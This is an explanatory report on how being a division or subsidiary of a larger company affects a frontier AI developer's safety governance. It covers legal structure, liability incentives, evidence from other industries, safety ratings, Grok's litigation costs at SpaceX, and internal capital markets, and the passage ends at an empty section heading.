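# Safety governance when a frontier AI developer is one division of a larger company

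## What changes when an AI developer is part of a larger company?

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable. Two of the best known, OpenAI and Anthropic, are stand-alone developers, meaning that AI is their main business and no larger company controls them. Many of the others are part of a group, which is a parent company and all the divisions and subsidiaries it controls. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have their own AI units, as do the Chinese groups Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. In February 2026 the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

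This matters for safety because it can change who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, how much to spend on testing it, and who may use it in the meantime. At a stand-alone developer, the chief executive and board have the final say, but in a group these decisions can go to people above them who are also responsible for a search engine or a satellite network. It is not obvious whether this helps or hurts safety. A parent with steady profits elsewhere can afford to hold a model back for some months, but it may also have a share price to defend and other businesses waiting for the model. Jeff Dean, who left Google in August 2026 to found a research company, suggested that life outside a public company would leave more room for decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Dean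 was talking about scientific research, but the same financial pressure could affect safety work.

### Divisions, subsidiaries and affiliates

A division is a part of a company that has its own managers but is not a separate legal entity. Its head is an employee, whom the company's chief executive can usually appoint and dismiss. A division cannot own anything, so the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the chips and the customer contracts belong to the company. It also cannot sign a contract with the company, because the two are legally the same party. If the head of a division wants to hold a model back and the chief executive wants to release it, the chief executive's decision stands unless the directors intervene.

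A subsidiary is a separate legal company that a parent controls, usually by holding most or all of the voting shares. It has its own board, which appoints its managers, and it can own models, borrow money and license its technology to the parent on written terms. Formally, this board stands between the parent's chief executive and the AI staff. But it has little independence if the parent owns all the shares, because the parent can then replace the directors. The law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, reduces that independence further. In a 1988 case between Anadarko Petroleum and its former parent, Panhandle Eastern, the state's Supreme Court held that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders. A subsidiary with outside shareholders has more protection, because they may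 sue a parent that runs it purely for its own benefit.

A company's affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner. A minority investor is not an affiliate. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, but such stakes do not let an investor choose most of the directors or overrule a decision about a model.

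The group board, the parent company's board of directors, is above all of these. Shareholders elect its members. The board appoints the chief executive, through whom it can overrule any manager in the group.

A company's organisation chart often doesn't match its legal structure. Google bought DeepMind, a British company, in 2014, and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, a research team that had never been a company. The merged unit, Google DeepMind, runs as a single division but contains a British subsidiary, and Google is itself a subsidiary of Alphabet. A person's title also may not show who runs a division. Demis Hassabis has been "chair" of Google DeepMind since Google's reorganisation of August 2026, but *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) describes his role as strategic and advisory. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the unit and reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive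 of both Google and Alphabet.

### The merger of SpaceX and xAI

xAI recently moved from one of these forms to another. Elon Musk founded it in 2023. In March 2025 it bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, for $33 billion in shares, and on 2 February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI. The combined company was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). At the time of the deal, xAI had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, and much of that revenue came from Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026).

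Before the merger, SpaceX and xAI were affiliates, with Musk controlling both and neither owning the other. The merger made xAI a subsidiary of SpaceX. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, SpaceX treated the deal as one between businesses under common control and restated its past results to include xAI's.

So the same person still has final authority after the merger, but xAI's losses now fall on the owners of a rocket and satellite business, who have included members of the public since it was listed in June 2026. The unit became SpaceXAI in July, and in October Musk announced that it would be renamed SpaceXSI, for "super intelligence", without giving a date (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*).

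### Safety functions and the three lines model

The safety function consists of the staff and committees that assess a model's dangers and can advise against or block its release or use. They test whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, look for signs that it deceives its operators, try to get around the safeguards against misuse, and report the results to whoever decides. The power to advise is much weaker than the power to block, because a team that can only advise can do excellent work and still be overruled every time.

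Most large Western developers have also published a safety framework, which sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, Google DeepMind in 2024, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI in 2025. The details vary, but the developer usually describes a dangerous capability, such as giving a person with little training real help towards a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It then tests its models at chosen points in their development. If a model reaches the threshold or comes close, the developer adds protections before going further, such as tighter security against theft of the weights or filters that block certain requests. If the protections are not good enough, it is supposed to hold the model back. The developer writes these rules itself and can change them. When the developer is part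 of a larger company, it also matters whether the rules cover only the laboratory that trained the model or every division that uses it.

Other industries have long had to decide where to put the people who check on a risky business, and they often use the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors published the current version in 2020. The first line is the business that takes the risk and earns money from it, and its managers have to control the risks of their own work. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists, who set limits, monitor the business and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs. Second-line staff are part of management, so they normally answer to the chief executive in the end, though many banks also give their chief risk officer a direct route to a board committee. Internal auditors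 report to the board because they may have to criticise the chief executive.

At an AI developer, the first line is the researchers and product teams who train and ship the models, and the second includes the people who test for dangerous capabilities. These categories fit imperfectly because many safety researchers both build the safeguards and judge whether they work, which puts them in both lines.

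In a corporate group, one division trains the model, another sells access to it, and a third builds it into a product, so there are several first lines, each responsible for part of the risk. Head office's legal, security and compliance staff form a second line, but they may not have the expertise to judge a test of whether a model could help someone build biological weapons. Internal auditors who have spent their careers on accounts and financial controls may never have examined an AI model.

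The three lines model has a mixed record in banking, where it has been used longest. The British Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had not prevented control failures at banks, partly because the lines had blurred and partly because the staff who brought in revenue dominated the staff who checked them. Defining the lines correctly does not give the checking staff in the second line any influence, and in a group they may face opposition from several revenue-earning businesses at once.

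### Who owns and runs the main developers

Developers differ a good deal in ownership but much less in how close the AI unit is to the chief executive. Reporting lines change often, and information about those at the Chinese groups comes mostly from press reports, so the table gives dates for the facts most likely to change.

Alexandr Wang was still in charge of AI at Meta in late November 2026, when *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported his warning that humanity may lose control. It is less clear who leads AI at Microsoft. In June, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) gave Mustafa Suleyman's title as chief executive of Microsoft AI. Two months later, Foley (2026) interviewed Ali Farhadi for *Microsoft 2.5* as leader of the Superintelligence team, which builds the company's own frontier models. Suleyman's direct reporting line to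 Satya Nadella, the group's chief executive, dates from a March 2024 letter to staff, which Sina's *DeepMind联合创始人加盟微软* (2026) summarises.

| Developer | Legal form | Head reports to | Group's main source of income | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Division of Google, containing a British subsidiary | Sundar Pichai, group chief executive (August 2026) | Advertising | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, just over half between them (2025) |
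| Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta) | Division | Mark Zuckerberg, group chief executive (2025) | Advertising | Zuckerberg, about 60% (2025) |
| Microsoft AI (Microsoft) | Division | Satya Nadella, group chief executive (March 2024) | Business software and cloud computing | No controlling holder (2025) |
| Amazon's AI model teams (Amazon) | Division | Andy Jassy, group chief executive (December 2025) | Retail by revenue, cloud computing by profit (2025) | No controlling holder; founder Jeff Bezos has around a tenth (2025) |
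| SpaceX's AI unit, formerly xAI (SpaceX) | Subsidiary (February 2026) | Elon Musk, group chief executive, who ran xAI in person at the merger (February 2026) | AI segment by revenue, satellite internet by profit (third quarter of 2026) | Musk, about 82% (June 2026) |
| Qwen team (Alibaba) | Part of the group's cloud business (2025) | Eddie Wu, group chief executive (2025) | Online retail | A partnership of senior managers can nominate most directors (2025) |
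| Seed (ByteDance) | Division of a private group | Liang Rubo, group chief executive (2025) | Advertising and online retail in its video apps | Founder Zhang Yiming, reportedly more than half (2025) |
| Hunyuan team (Tencent) | Division | Martin Lau, group president (December 2025) | Games, advertising and payments | No majority holder; the investment company Prosus is the largest (2025) |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | Its own board | Subscriptions to ChatGPT | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors (October 2025) |
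| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Its own board | Sales of its Claude models, largely to businesses | A trust with no financial stake can elect most directors (2025) |

A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI has a controlling body, the Foundation, but the Foundation does not run an advertising or cloud business whose interests might compete with OpenAI's.

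In these larger companies, the head of AI generally reports directly to the top executive. The AI unit can therefore quickly reach the person who can settle a dispute, but that person is also responsible for everything else the company sells. Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. SpaceX has also declared itself a controlled company, which is a listed company where one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. Controlled companies may skip some of the stock exchange's governance rules.

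### How far "conglomerate" fits

Strictly, a conglomerate is a group of unrelated businesses, such as General Electric when it made jet engines, owned a television network and lent money. People also use the word loosely for any diversified group. The difference matters because much of the economic research on how parent companies treat their divisions either covers unrelated businesses or counts a firm as diversified if it reports results in at least two industries.

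SpaceX comes closest to being a conglomerate in the strict sense. The investor Tomasz Tunguz called it an "AI-era conglomerate" after reading its prospectus. In 2025 Starlink, the satellite internet service, brought in 61% of revenue, space launches 22% and AI, including the social network X, 17%. The strategy scholar Richard Rumelt's 1974 scale offers a rough test. A firm is diversified if no single business supplies 70% of its revenue, and its diversification is unrelated if its largest group of connected businesses also supplies less than 70%. Starlink's satellites go up on SpaceX's own rockets, so the two businesses are connected. Together they made up 83% of revenue in 2025, which makes SpaceX's diversification related by this test.

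By the third quarter of 2026 their share was down to about 48%. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the AI segment had grown to $7.56 billion of the company's $14.6 billion in revenue. On Rumelt's scale SpaceX had become an unrelated group within a year, at least if AI has no real connection to rockets. Musk says data centres in orbit will connect them, but that idea was still largely theoretical at the time of the merger. Part of the AI segment's revenue comes from leasing computing capacity to rival developers, Anthropic and Google. Starlink and the rest of the connectivity business still earned $2.37 billion of the quarter's $2.79 billion in operating income.

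Alphabet owns some distant ventures, such as the self-driving car firm Waymo, but its AI division supplies its core businesses directly. Hassabis described Google DeepMind to its staff as the "AI engine room of Google". Its Gemini models are used in search and in a chatbot app with more than 950 million monthly users. Kavukcuoglu oversees both the app and the research. Microsoft's new reporting segments also do not separate its AI laboratory from its other businesses. MediaPost's *Microsoft Changes Reporting Structure To Reflect Shift To AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company said it would replace its three segments with two, one of them called "Agents and Infra".

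Findings about unrelated businesses may therefore not apply to Alphabet or Microsoft. A television network loses nothing when a jet-engine division of the same company delays a product, but Google's search and cloud businesses may have to wait when Google DeepMind delays a model, which gives their managers a reason to press for release. Those managers also have a reason to want dangerous flaws found, since the flaws would reach their own customers. Research on how head offices divide scarce money probably applies best, because every corporate group has to do that. Research that assumes a head office remote from the technology applies less well, at least where the chief executive has staked the company on AI.

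### Four channels

Being part of a larger company can change how an AI developer manages risk in four ways. The first is through incentives, meaning what the parent stands to gain from a release and to lose from an accident or a delay. These can be very large. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's finance chief warned that failure of the company's AI bet would be "very, very bad in financial terms". The second is through shared resources. Safety teams compete for money and chips with product teams across the whole group, and headquarters divides these scarce resources among its divisions in what economists call an internal capital market. The third is through internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company or group that built it. A large group can use a model in many of its businesses before the public has access. The fourth is through the group board,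 whose directors can overrule everyone else but must also oversee all the group's other businesses.

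## Does a parent company make its AI division more careful or less?

A company that cares only about profit will hold back a dangerous product if it expects an accident to cost more than the delay. Being part of a larger company raises both costs. The parent has more money for victims to claim and more business for a scandal to damage, but it also has other divisions that want the product soon.

### Reasons to take more care

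A company can't pay out more than it owns. If its AI model causes $100 billion of damage and the whole company is worth $20 billion, the other $80 billion falls on the victims or on taxpayers, and the owners have no financial reason to prevent that part of the loss. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". The economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell argued in 1986 that judgment-proof companies will tend to take too little care. When a company goes bankrupt, people with claims against it usually share whatever is left with its other creditors. Character.ai, a start-up that families of teenagers had sued over its chatbots, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, as Kahn notes in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026). Alphabet could pay damages that would ruin most AI start-ups, so in theory it should take more care to avoid them.

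After an AI accident, a parent company can also lose customers in its other businesses. A hospital that stops trusting Google's AI may move its email and records elsewhere too, and a government angry about a chatbot may refuse a licence to a satellite service. But a parent company can survive a scandal that would put a stand-alone developer out of business. Anthropic sells little besides its models and presents itself as the safety-minded choice, so the same accident might cost it a larger share of its income than it would cost Google. It is therefore hard to say in general which kind of company has more reason to protect its reputation.

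A clearer advantage of a rich parent is that it can pay for a delay. A developer without one has to cover its chips and staff from sales or new investment, and both come more easily after an impressive release. xAI, which was in debt, was in this position until SpaceX bought it. SpaceX held $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), which would pay for a long delay if its managers wanted one.

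### Reasons to take less care

When Google DeepMind holds back a model, its parent also loses what search and cloud computing would have earned from it, whereas a stand-alone developer loses only its own sales. The pressure to release probably grows as AI becomes a larger part of the group. AI now brings in about half of SpaceX's revenue, though Gerut attributes the growth partly to computing leases and to the purchase of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. SpaceX would keep most of that income if it delayed the next version of its chatbot, Grok. AI's share of revenue can therefore overstate how much a parent needs a particular model.

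The managers who decide when to release a model usually own only a small part of the company, and they care how their superiors judge them. Annual targets for revenue or users reward a release this year, while any accident may happen after the manager has collected a bonus and moved on. Stand-alone companies have targets too, but the head of a division may also have to help the search or advertising business meet its targets.

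A parent can also put its AI lab in a subsidiary. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but don't owe its debts, and courts usually treat a parent like any other shareholder. People harmed by the lab could then usually claim only the subsidiary's assets, whereas they could claim the parent's if the lab were a division.

### A worked example

Suppose that a developer can release a model now or after several more months of safety work. Early release is worth $0.5 billion to the developer and carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The extra work would remove the risk. The developer cares only about money, and it must pay for any damage as far as its assets allow. It will release early if

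G > p × min(D, W)

where G is the gain from early release, p is the probability of the accident, D is the damage and W is the wealth that victims can reach. The expression min(D, W) means whichever of D and W is smaller, since nobody can collect more than the damage or more than the developer has.

| Company | Gain from early release | Most it can lose | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
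| Stand-alone firm worth $20bn | $0.5bn | $20bn | $0.2bn | Releases |
| Group that can pay in full | $0.5bn | $100bn | $1bn | Waits |
| Group with the lab in a limited-liability subsidiary worth $20bn | $0.5bn | $20bn | $0.2bn | Releases |
| Group that can pay in full and whose core business gains a further $1bn | $1.5bn | $100bn | $1bn | Releases |

The expected damage to the public is $1 billion in every row. The only group that holds back the model is the one that can pay for the damage in full and has no other business waiting for the model.

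The group with the extra $1 billion would gain $1.5 billion by releasing, which is more than the expected damage, but the public could still end up worse off. Much of what a search or cloud business earns by launching first may come from customers taken from competitors, and that part of the gain is a loss to those competitors.

A company that would gain $0.5 billion by not waiting, at a 1% risk of an accident, will wait if victims could collect more than $50 billion from it. Investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars each in early 2026, so on paper both would wait in this example even without a parent. A rich parent matters more for smaller developers and for larger accidents. However, a company's market value is mostly an estimate of its future profits, and an accident could wipe out much of it, so victims may be able to collect far less than the company was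 worth the day before.

Once the core business stands to gain a further $1 billion, the group won't wait, however wealthy it is, because it never expects to pay more than $1 billion in damages. It would wait only if the accident would also cost its other businesses more than $50 billion, for example by driving customers away. The parent with a $20 billion subsidiary would wait if the accident would cost its other businesses more than $30 billion, since limited liability doesn't stop customers from leaving.

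Care also includes how much a company spends on testing before release. Suppose $0.3 billion of tests would halve the risk without delaying the release. The tests would reduce the $20 billion stand-alone firm's expected loss by only $0.1 billion, so it skips them. They would reduce the expected loss by $0.5 billion for the group that releases for the sake of its core business, so it pays for them. A group could therefore release a model too soon and still test it better than a smaller rival would.

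### What the example leaves out

The most serious omission is harm that nobody could pay for. Many AI researchers worry about models that could help someone start a pandemic or that could escape human control. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of $30 trillion in damage, about a year's output of the American economy. The expected damage is $3 billion, but a group worth $3 trillion would expect to lose at most $0.3 billion of its own, so it would release the model for a gain of $0.5 billion. Even the richest company can therefore be judgment-proof if the accident is large enough. If most people died, there might be nobody left to sue. Owners and managers would still want to stay alive, but that is equally true at a stand-alone developer.

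The example also assumes that a developer pays whenever its model does damage. That would be true under strict liability, which holds a developer responsible even if it was careful. Kahn compares this to a tiger owner's liability, and reports that support for applying it to frontier AI was growing in October 2026. If victims have to prove negligence instead, they will sometimes fail, so any developer faces less legal risk.

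Nobody knows the true probability of an accident either. If the lab's managers put it at 0.4% instead of 1%, even the group that can pay in full expects to lose only $0.4 billion and releases the product. People who want to ship a product may easily believe the lower number. A rich parent therefore helps only if somebody gives its managers an honest estimate and they accept it.

Competition can also weaken the case for delaying a release. A delay protects the public less if a rival is about to release a similar model, and the developer may lose customers who don't come back. Independent developers face this too, but a larger group may lose customers in several of its businesses.

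### Evidence from other industries

Economists have measured some of these effects in industries with better data than AI. The clearest evidence on limited liability comes from *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020), a study of toxic waste in the United States. A company that pollutes land may have to pay for the cleanup many years later, and the bill can be more than the company owns. The Environmental Protection Agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco. Both filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of the money.

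Before 1998, federal courts in some regions made a parent company pay for its subsidiary's pollution cleanup if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. Courts in other regions rarely held parents liable. The Supreme Court's Bestfoods ruling that year rejected the broader rules, which gave parents with plants in the first group of regions more protection and changed little for the rest.

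Akey and Appel compared the two sets of plants from 1994 to 2003, using the plants' own reports to the agency. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies. They subtracted the change in the unaffected plants from the change in the affected ones, a method called difference-in-differences, so that a nationwide trend wouldn't distort the result. They also compared plants with the same parent, which rules out many differences between companies as explanations.

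Over the five years after the ruling, the plants whose parents had gained protection increased the toxic waste they put into the ground by 5–9% relative to the others. They also made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production processes. Output and employment barely changed, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they spent less on prevention. Most of the increase came from subsidiaries in weak financial health, which fits the theory, since a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. The effect was also stronger at plants with publicly traded parents, and at companies whose executives earned more when the share price was volatile.

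This is strong evidence that limited liability makes companies less careful, because the companies didn't choose when or where the law would change. But the effect is fairly small. Real plants adjusted by a few per cent, perhaps because other environmental laws still applied to them, whereas the group in the worked example switches completely from waiting to releasing. An AI lab's reaction could be larger or smaller. Regulators can often trace waste in a landfill to its source, but tracing damage from an AI model is much harder.

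How a group arranges its subsidiaries may also matter. According to the Strategic Management Society, a study in its journal found 39% more toxic emissions with each additional layer in a corporate hierarchy. That figure needs more caution, because a group may deliberately place its dirtiest plants furthest from the parent, in which case the layers would be a result of the pollution.

Nuclear power offers a test of how a new owner affects safety at a hazardous operation. Around 2000, American utilities with state-regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers, which sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money. Others expected them to manage the reactors better, partly because, as Hausman's 2011 working paper explains, an unsafe reactor has to shut down, which is expensive.

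Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences and several measures of safety to compare reactors that were sold with those that weren't. She found that after the sales, safety improved and the reactors generated more electricity. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of an outage on to its customers, but an independent producer lost sales every day its reactor was idle, so the precautions that kept it running also made money.

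This is evidence against the view that owners under more commercial pressure must be more dangerous. But the reactors got new owners and lost their price regulation together, so the study can't fully separate the two effects. It also provides little evidence about the benefit of a rich parent, because federal law limits what any reactor owner has to pay after a major accident. An AI developer may not face the same incentive as a reactor owner, since a model with a dangerous ability can keep earning money until someone misuses it. The nuclear result would apply to AI better if regulators could order an unsafe model offline, or if customers left at the first sign of trouble. The study measured ordinary operating problems, and no American reactor melted down in those years, so the improvement isn't direct evidence that a disaster became less likely.

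Evidence from ordinary workplaces supports the argument that having more money makes a company more careful. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched a government survey of injuries at American workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with their owners' accounts. When a company's debt relative to its assets rose by one standard deviation, a large but not extraordinary increase, injuries the following year were higher by 5.6% of the average rate. For injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day, the increase was 6.5%.

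Debt might not be the cause, since a badly managed company could both borrow too much and hurt more people. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. Their results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowers the injury rate by 8.4–11.9%. They point out that safety spending is easy to cut when a company is short of cash, because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure.

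In contrast, Filer and Golbe found in 2003 that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations, although Cohn and Wardlaw note that the sample was small and that violations are not the same as injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw's own evidence is more convincing because they found the same effect for three separate changes in cash flow. It suggests that a parent with steady profits could make an AI lab safer, as long as headquarters passes the money on. However, they measured the resources of whole companies and did not compare divisions with independent firms.

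Even a profitable parent can create pressure to cut corners if it is on course to miss investors' profit expectations. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, the accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found injury rates 12% higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. They suggest that managers raised workloads and cut spending on maintenance and training to meet the forecasts. If the same thing happens at AI companies, being part of a listed group could hurt safety even in a good year, though a listed stand-alone developer would face the same risk.

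### Do developers inside groups get lower safety ratings?

The most detailed public comparison of AI developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. These ranged from developers' tests for dangerous abilities to their protections for whistleblowers. The evidence came from published documents and a survey of the companies, with a cut-off date of 3 June 2026.

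The scores run from 0 to 4. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI got 0.65 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek got 0.47, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Both failed, as did the French company Mistral, which came last. Fortune (2025) reported the ranks from the December 2025 edition, which show how much can change in about half a year.

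| Developer | Ownership in July 2026 | Rank of eight, December 2025 | Rank of nine, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stand-alone | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | Stand-alone | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | AI division of a larger company | 6 | 4 |
| Z.ai | Stand-alone | 5 | 5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of Alibaba | 8 | 6 |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 | 4 | 7 |
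| DeepSeek | Stand-alone, though its founder also controls a hedge fund | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral | Stand-alone | Not rated | 9 |

The two best-rated and two worst-rated developers are all stand-alone companies, while the developers that belong to groups rank between third and seventh. If ownership affects the ratings, its effect is smaller than that of the differences between Anthropic and Mistral, which are both stand-alone.

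Stand-alone developers look better among the American companies alone, where Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places, ahead of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, found similar results in July 2025, giving Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. But this compares only two companies with three, and the two leaders are hardly separate pieces of evidence about ownership, because former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and the companies share much of their early history.

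Founders and company age could explain a good deal of the difference in safety scores between stand-alone developers and divisions. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety. DeepMind's founders were talking about the dangers of advanced AI before they sold their company to Google, and might have built a careful lab under any owner. xAI is much younger and has had less time to build a safety staff. Founders also choose whom to sell to, and those who worry most about safety may refuse to sell at all. A stand-alone developer might then score high because its founders already cared about safety, rather than because independence made it more careful.

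A developer's country also matters. None of the three Chinese developers had published a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. With so few companies, we can't separate the effect of ownership from these other differences. The index leaves out Microsoft, Amazon, ByteDance and Tencent, so half of the large groups discussed here have no score.

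Hausman compared many reactors before and after they changed hands, but AI has only one recent case. In the Future of Life Institute's safety ranking, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh after SpaceX bought it, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. This is weak evidence about the effect of the merger. The reviewers' evidence ended only four months after it, and much of the criticism of Grok concerned earlier events. Meta and Alibaba Cloud each rose two places over the same period without changing owner, so companies can move about this far for other reasons.

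The scores are also a weak measure of care because they depend heavily on what a company publishes. A corporate group with cautious lawyers might do good safety work and say little about it, while a stand-alone developer that sells itself on safety has more reason to publish. As eWeek cautions, the scores also don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives. They recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group. Top executives therefore seem able to overrule the safety function at both companies, though only Google DeepMind has a parent. Anthropic and OpenAI have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, as have Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities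 grow* (2026). Some of these developers now make a pause conditional on what their competitors do, which suggests that competition matters more here than ownership.

### What Grok's legal troubles cost SpaceX

The argument that a parent company makes its AI lab more careful depends on the lab's harms costing the parent something, as they have at SpaceX. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025, partly because of complaints about such images. SpaceX has not said how much of the money relates to Grok.

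SpaceX didn't yet own xAI in December 2025, so the reserve covers xAI only because of the restated accounts. SpaceX's pre-merger owners therefore took on a share of the cost of things xAI had done without them. A buyer can look for such problems before the deal and pay less if it finds any, but after the deal it has a financial reason to prevent new ones.

The strength of that reason depends on the amount. The $530 million was about 2% of the $24.7 billion in cash that SpaceX reported for the same date, and less than the AI segment took in during an average week in the third quarter of 2026. The sum would matter a great deal to a small start-up, but it would hardly force SpaceX to change its plans.

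*SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (MLex, 2026) reports a later, lower figure from SpaceX's first quarterly filing, published in August. The decline might mean that SpaceX had paid some claims or expected to lose less, but it doesn't show that Grok had become safer. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists disputes over privacy and patents alongside those over Grok's images, so a change in any of them could have moved the total. Companies record such reserves only for losses they consider probable and can reasonably estimate, which leaves out the rare disasters that matter most in AI.

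The reserve also doesn't prove that SpaceX would pay if the claims became very large, because a group's accounts include the debts of all its subsidiaries, whether or not the parent is legally responsible for them. If xAI owed more than it was worth, SpaceX might be able to let it go bankrupt and keep the rocket and satellite businesses.

Governments can put pressure on the rest of a group in other ways. In April 2026, SpaceX warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into Grok's images. It was unclear whether the warning referred to all of SpaceX or only xAI (Satter, Wang and Dastin, 2026). Oregon and Virginia have since sued SpaceX over images on X and Grok, according to CFi.CN's *SpaceX遭两州起诉 AI业务1.7万亿估值面临考验* (2026).

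When X defied a Brazilian judge's orders in 2024, the judge blocked the social network and froze the local bank accounts of Starlink, a SpaceX business, to help secure payment of X's fines. X and SpaceX had not yet merged and were only affiliates. A parent that expects governments to act this way has a reason to watch its AI subsidiary closely, even if an American court would never make it pay the subsidiary's debts.

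## What happens to safety work when a group shares its money and compute?

Safety work needs staff and, increasingly, computer chips. To test whether a model can break into a network, a safety team may give it hundreds of long tasks, repeat each one many times, and then retrain copies of the model to see what a determined attacker could get it to do. In a group, these tests need the same chips that train the next model, run the products and serve cloud customers. Economists' research on internal capital markets is about money, but much of it should also apply to chips.

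### Three theories of how headquarters divides money

In 1997 the economist Jeremy Stein explained why a group might invest better than separate companies would. Outside investors can't easily tell a good project from a bad one, and the managers of both ask for more money, so investors give every company less than a good project could use. Headquarters knows its divisions better than outsiders do, and it can move money between them without their consent. Suppose two divisions could each raise $1 billion on their own, and one earns 20% on its investments while the other earns 5%. As separate companies they would make $250 million in total, but headquarters could put the full $2 billion into the better one and make $400 million.

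Stein called this "winner-picking". He argued that it works best when headquarters oversees a few divisions in related businesses, because headquarters then only has to rank them correctly. It may still do so even if it is too optimistic about the whole industry.

A safety team competes poorly for a group's shared money and compute because it has no revenue, and nobody can count the accidents it prevents. Headquarters could therefore be very good at directing resources to the most promising projects and still underfund its safety staff. But the same control over resources would let a chief executive who takes the danger seriously fund safety work generously, without having to persuade any investor first.

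David Scharfstein and Stein offered a less flattering theory in 2000. In their model, the head of a division can spend time running the business or making himself harder to replace, for instance by looking for another job. The head of a weak division gives up less by neglecting the business, so he spends more time making himself harder to replace. The chief executive then has to offer him something to stay. An owner would offer cash, but a hired chief executive has a limited amount to spend freely and would rather keep it for his own purposes. He instead offers a bigger investment budget, which costs the shareholders more but costs him little. As a result, weak divisions get too much money and strong ones too little.

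In AI, the people with the best outside offers are often the strongest researchers, so bargaining may favour their part of the company instead. The idea of rewarding people with budget still fits fairly well. When Meta was recruiting for its new AI lab in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg promised more computing power per researcher than any competitor offered. A safety researcher with outside offers can also bargain for chips, but a team of less sought-after testers probably can't.

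Raghuram Rajan, Henri Servaes and Luigi Zingales published a third theory in the same year. In their model, a division can choose the investment that is best for the whole company or a poorer one whose profits other divisions can't take. Headquarters can't credibly promise how it will share the profits, so a strong division that expects a weak one to take part of its gains will choose the poorer investment. Headquarters can reduce the problem by giving the weak division more money, which makes the two more equal and cooperation more attractive. The subsidy is wasteful, but it may be less wasteful than divisions refusing to work together.

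Divisions could underinvest in shared safety tools. If an AI lab builds a good system for detecting misuse, the cloud and consumer divisions benefit but the lab pays for it. Each division may prefer to build something smaller for its own products.

### What later studies found

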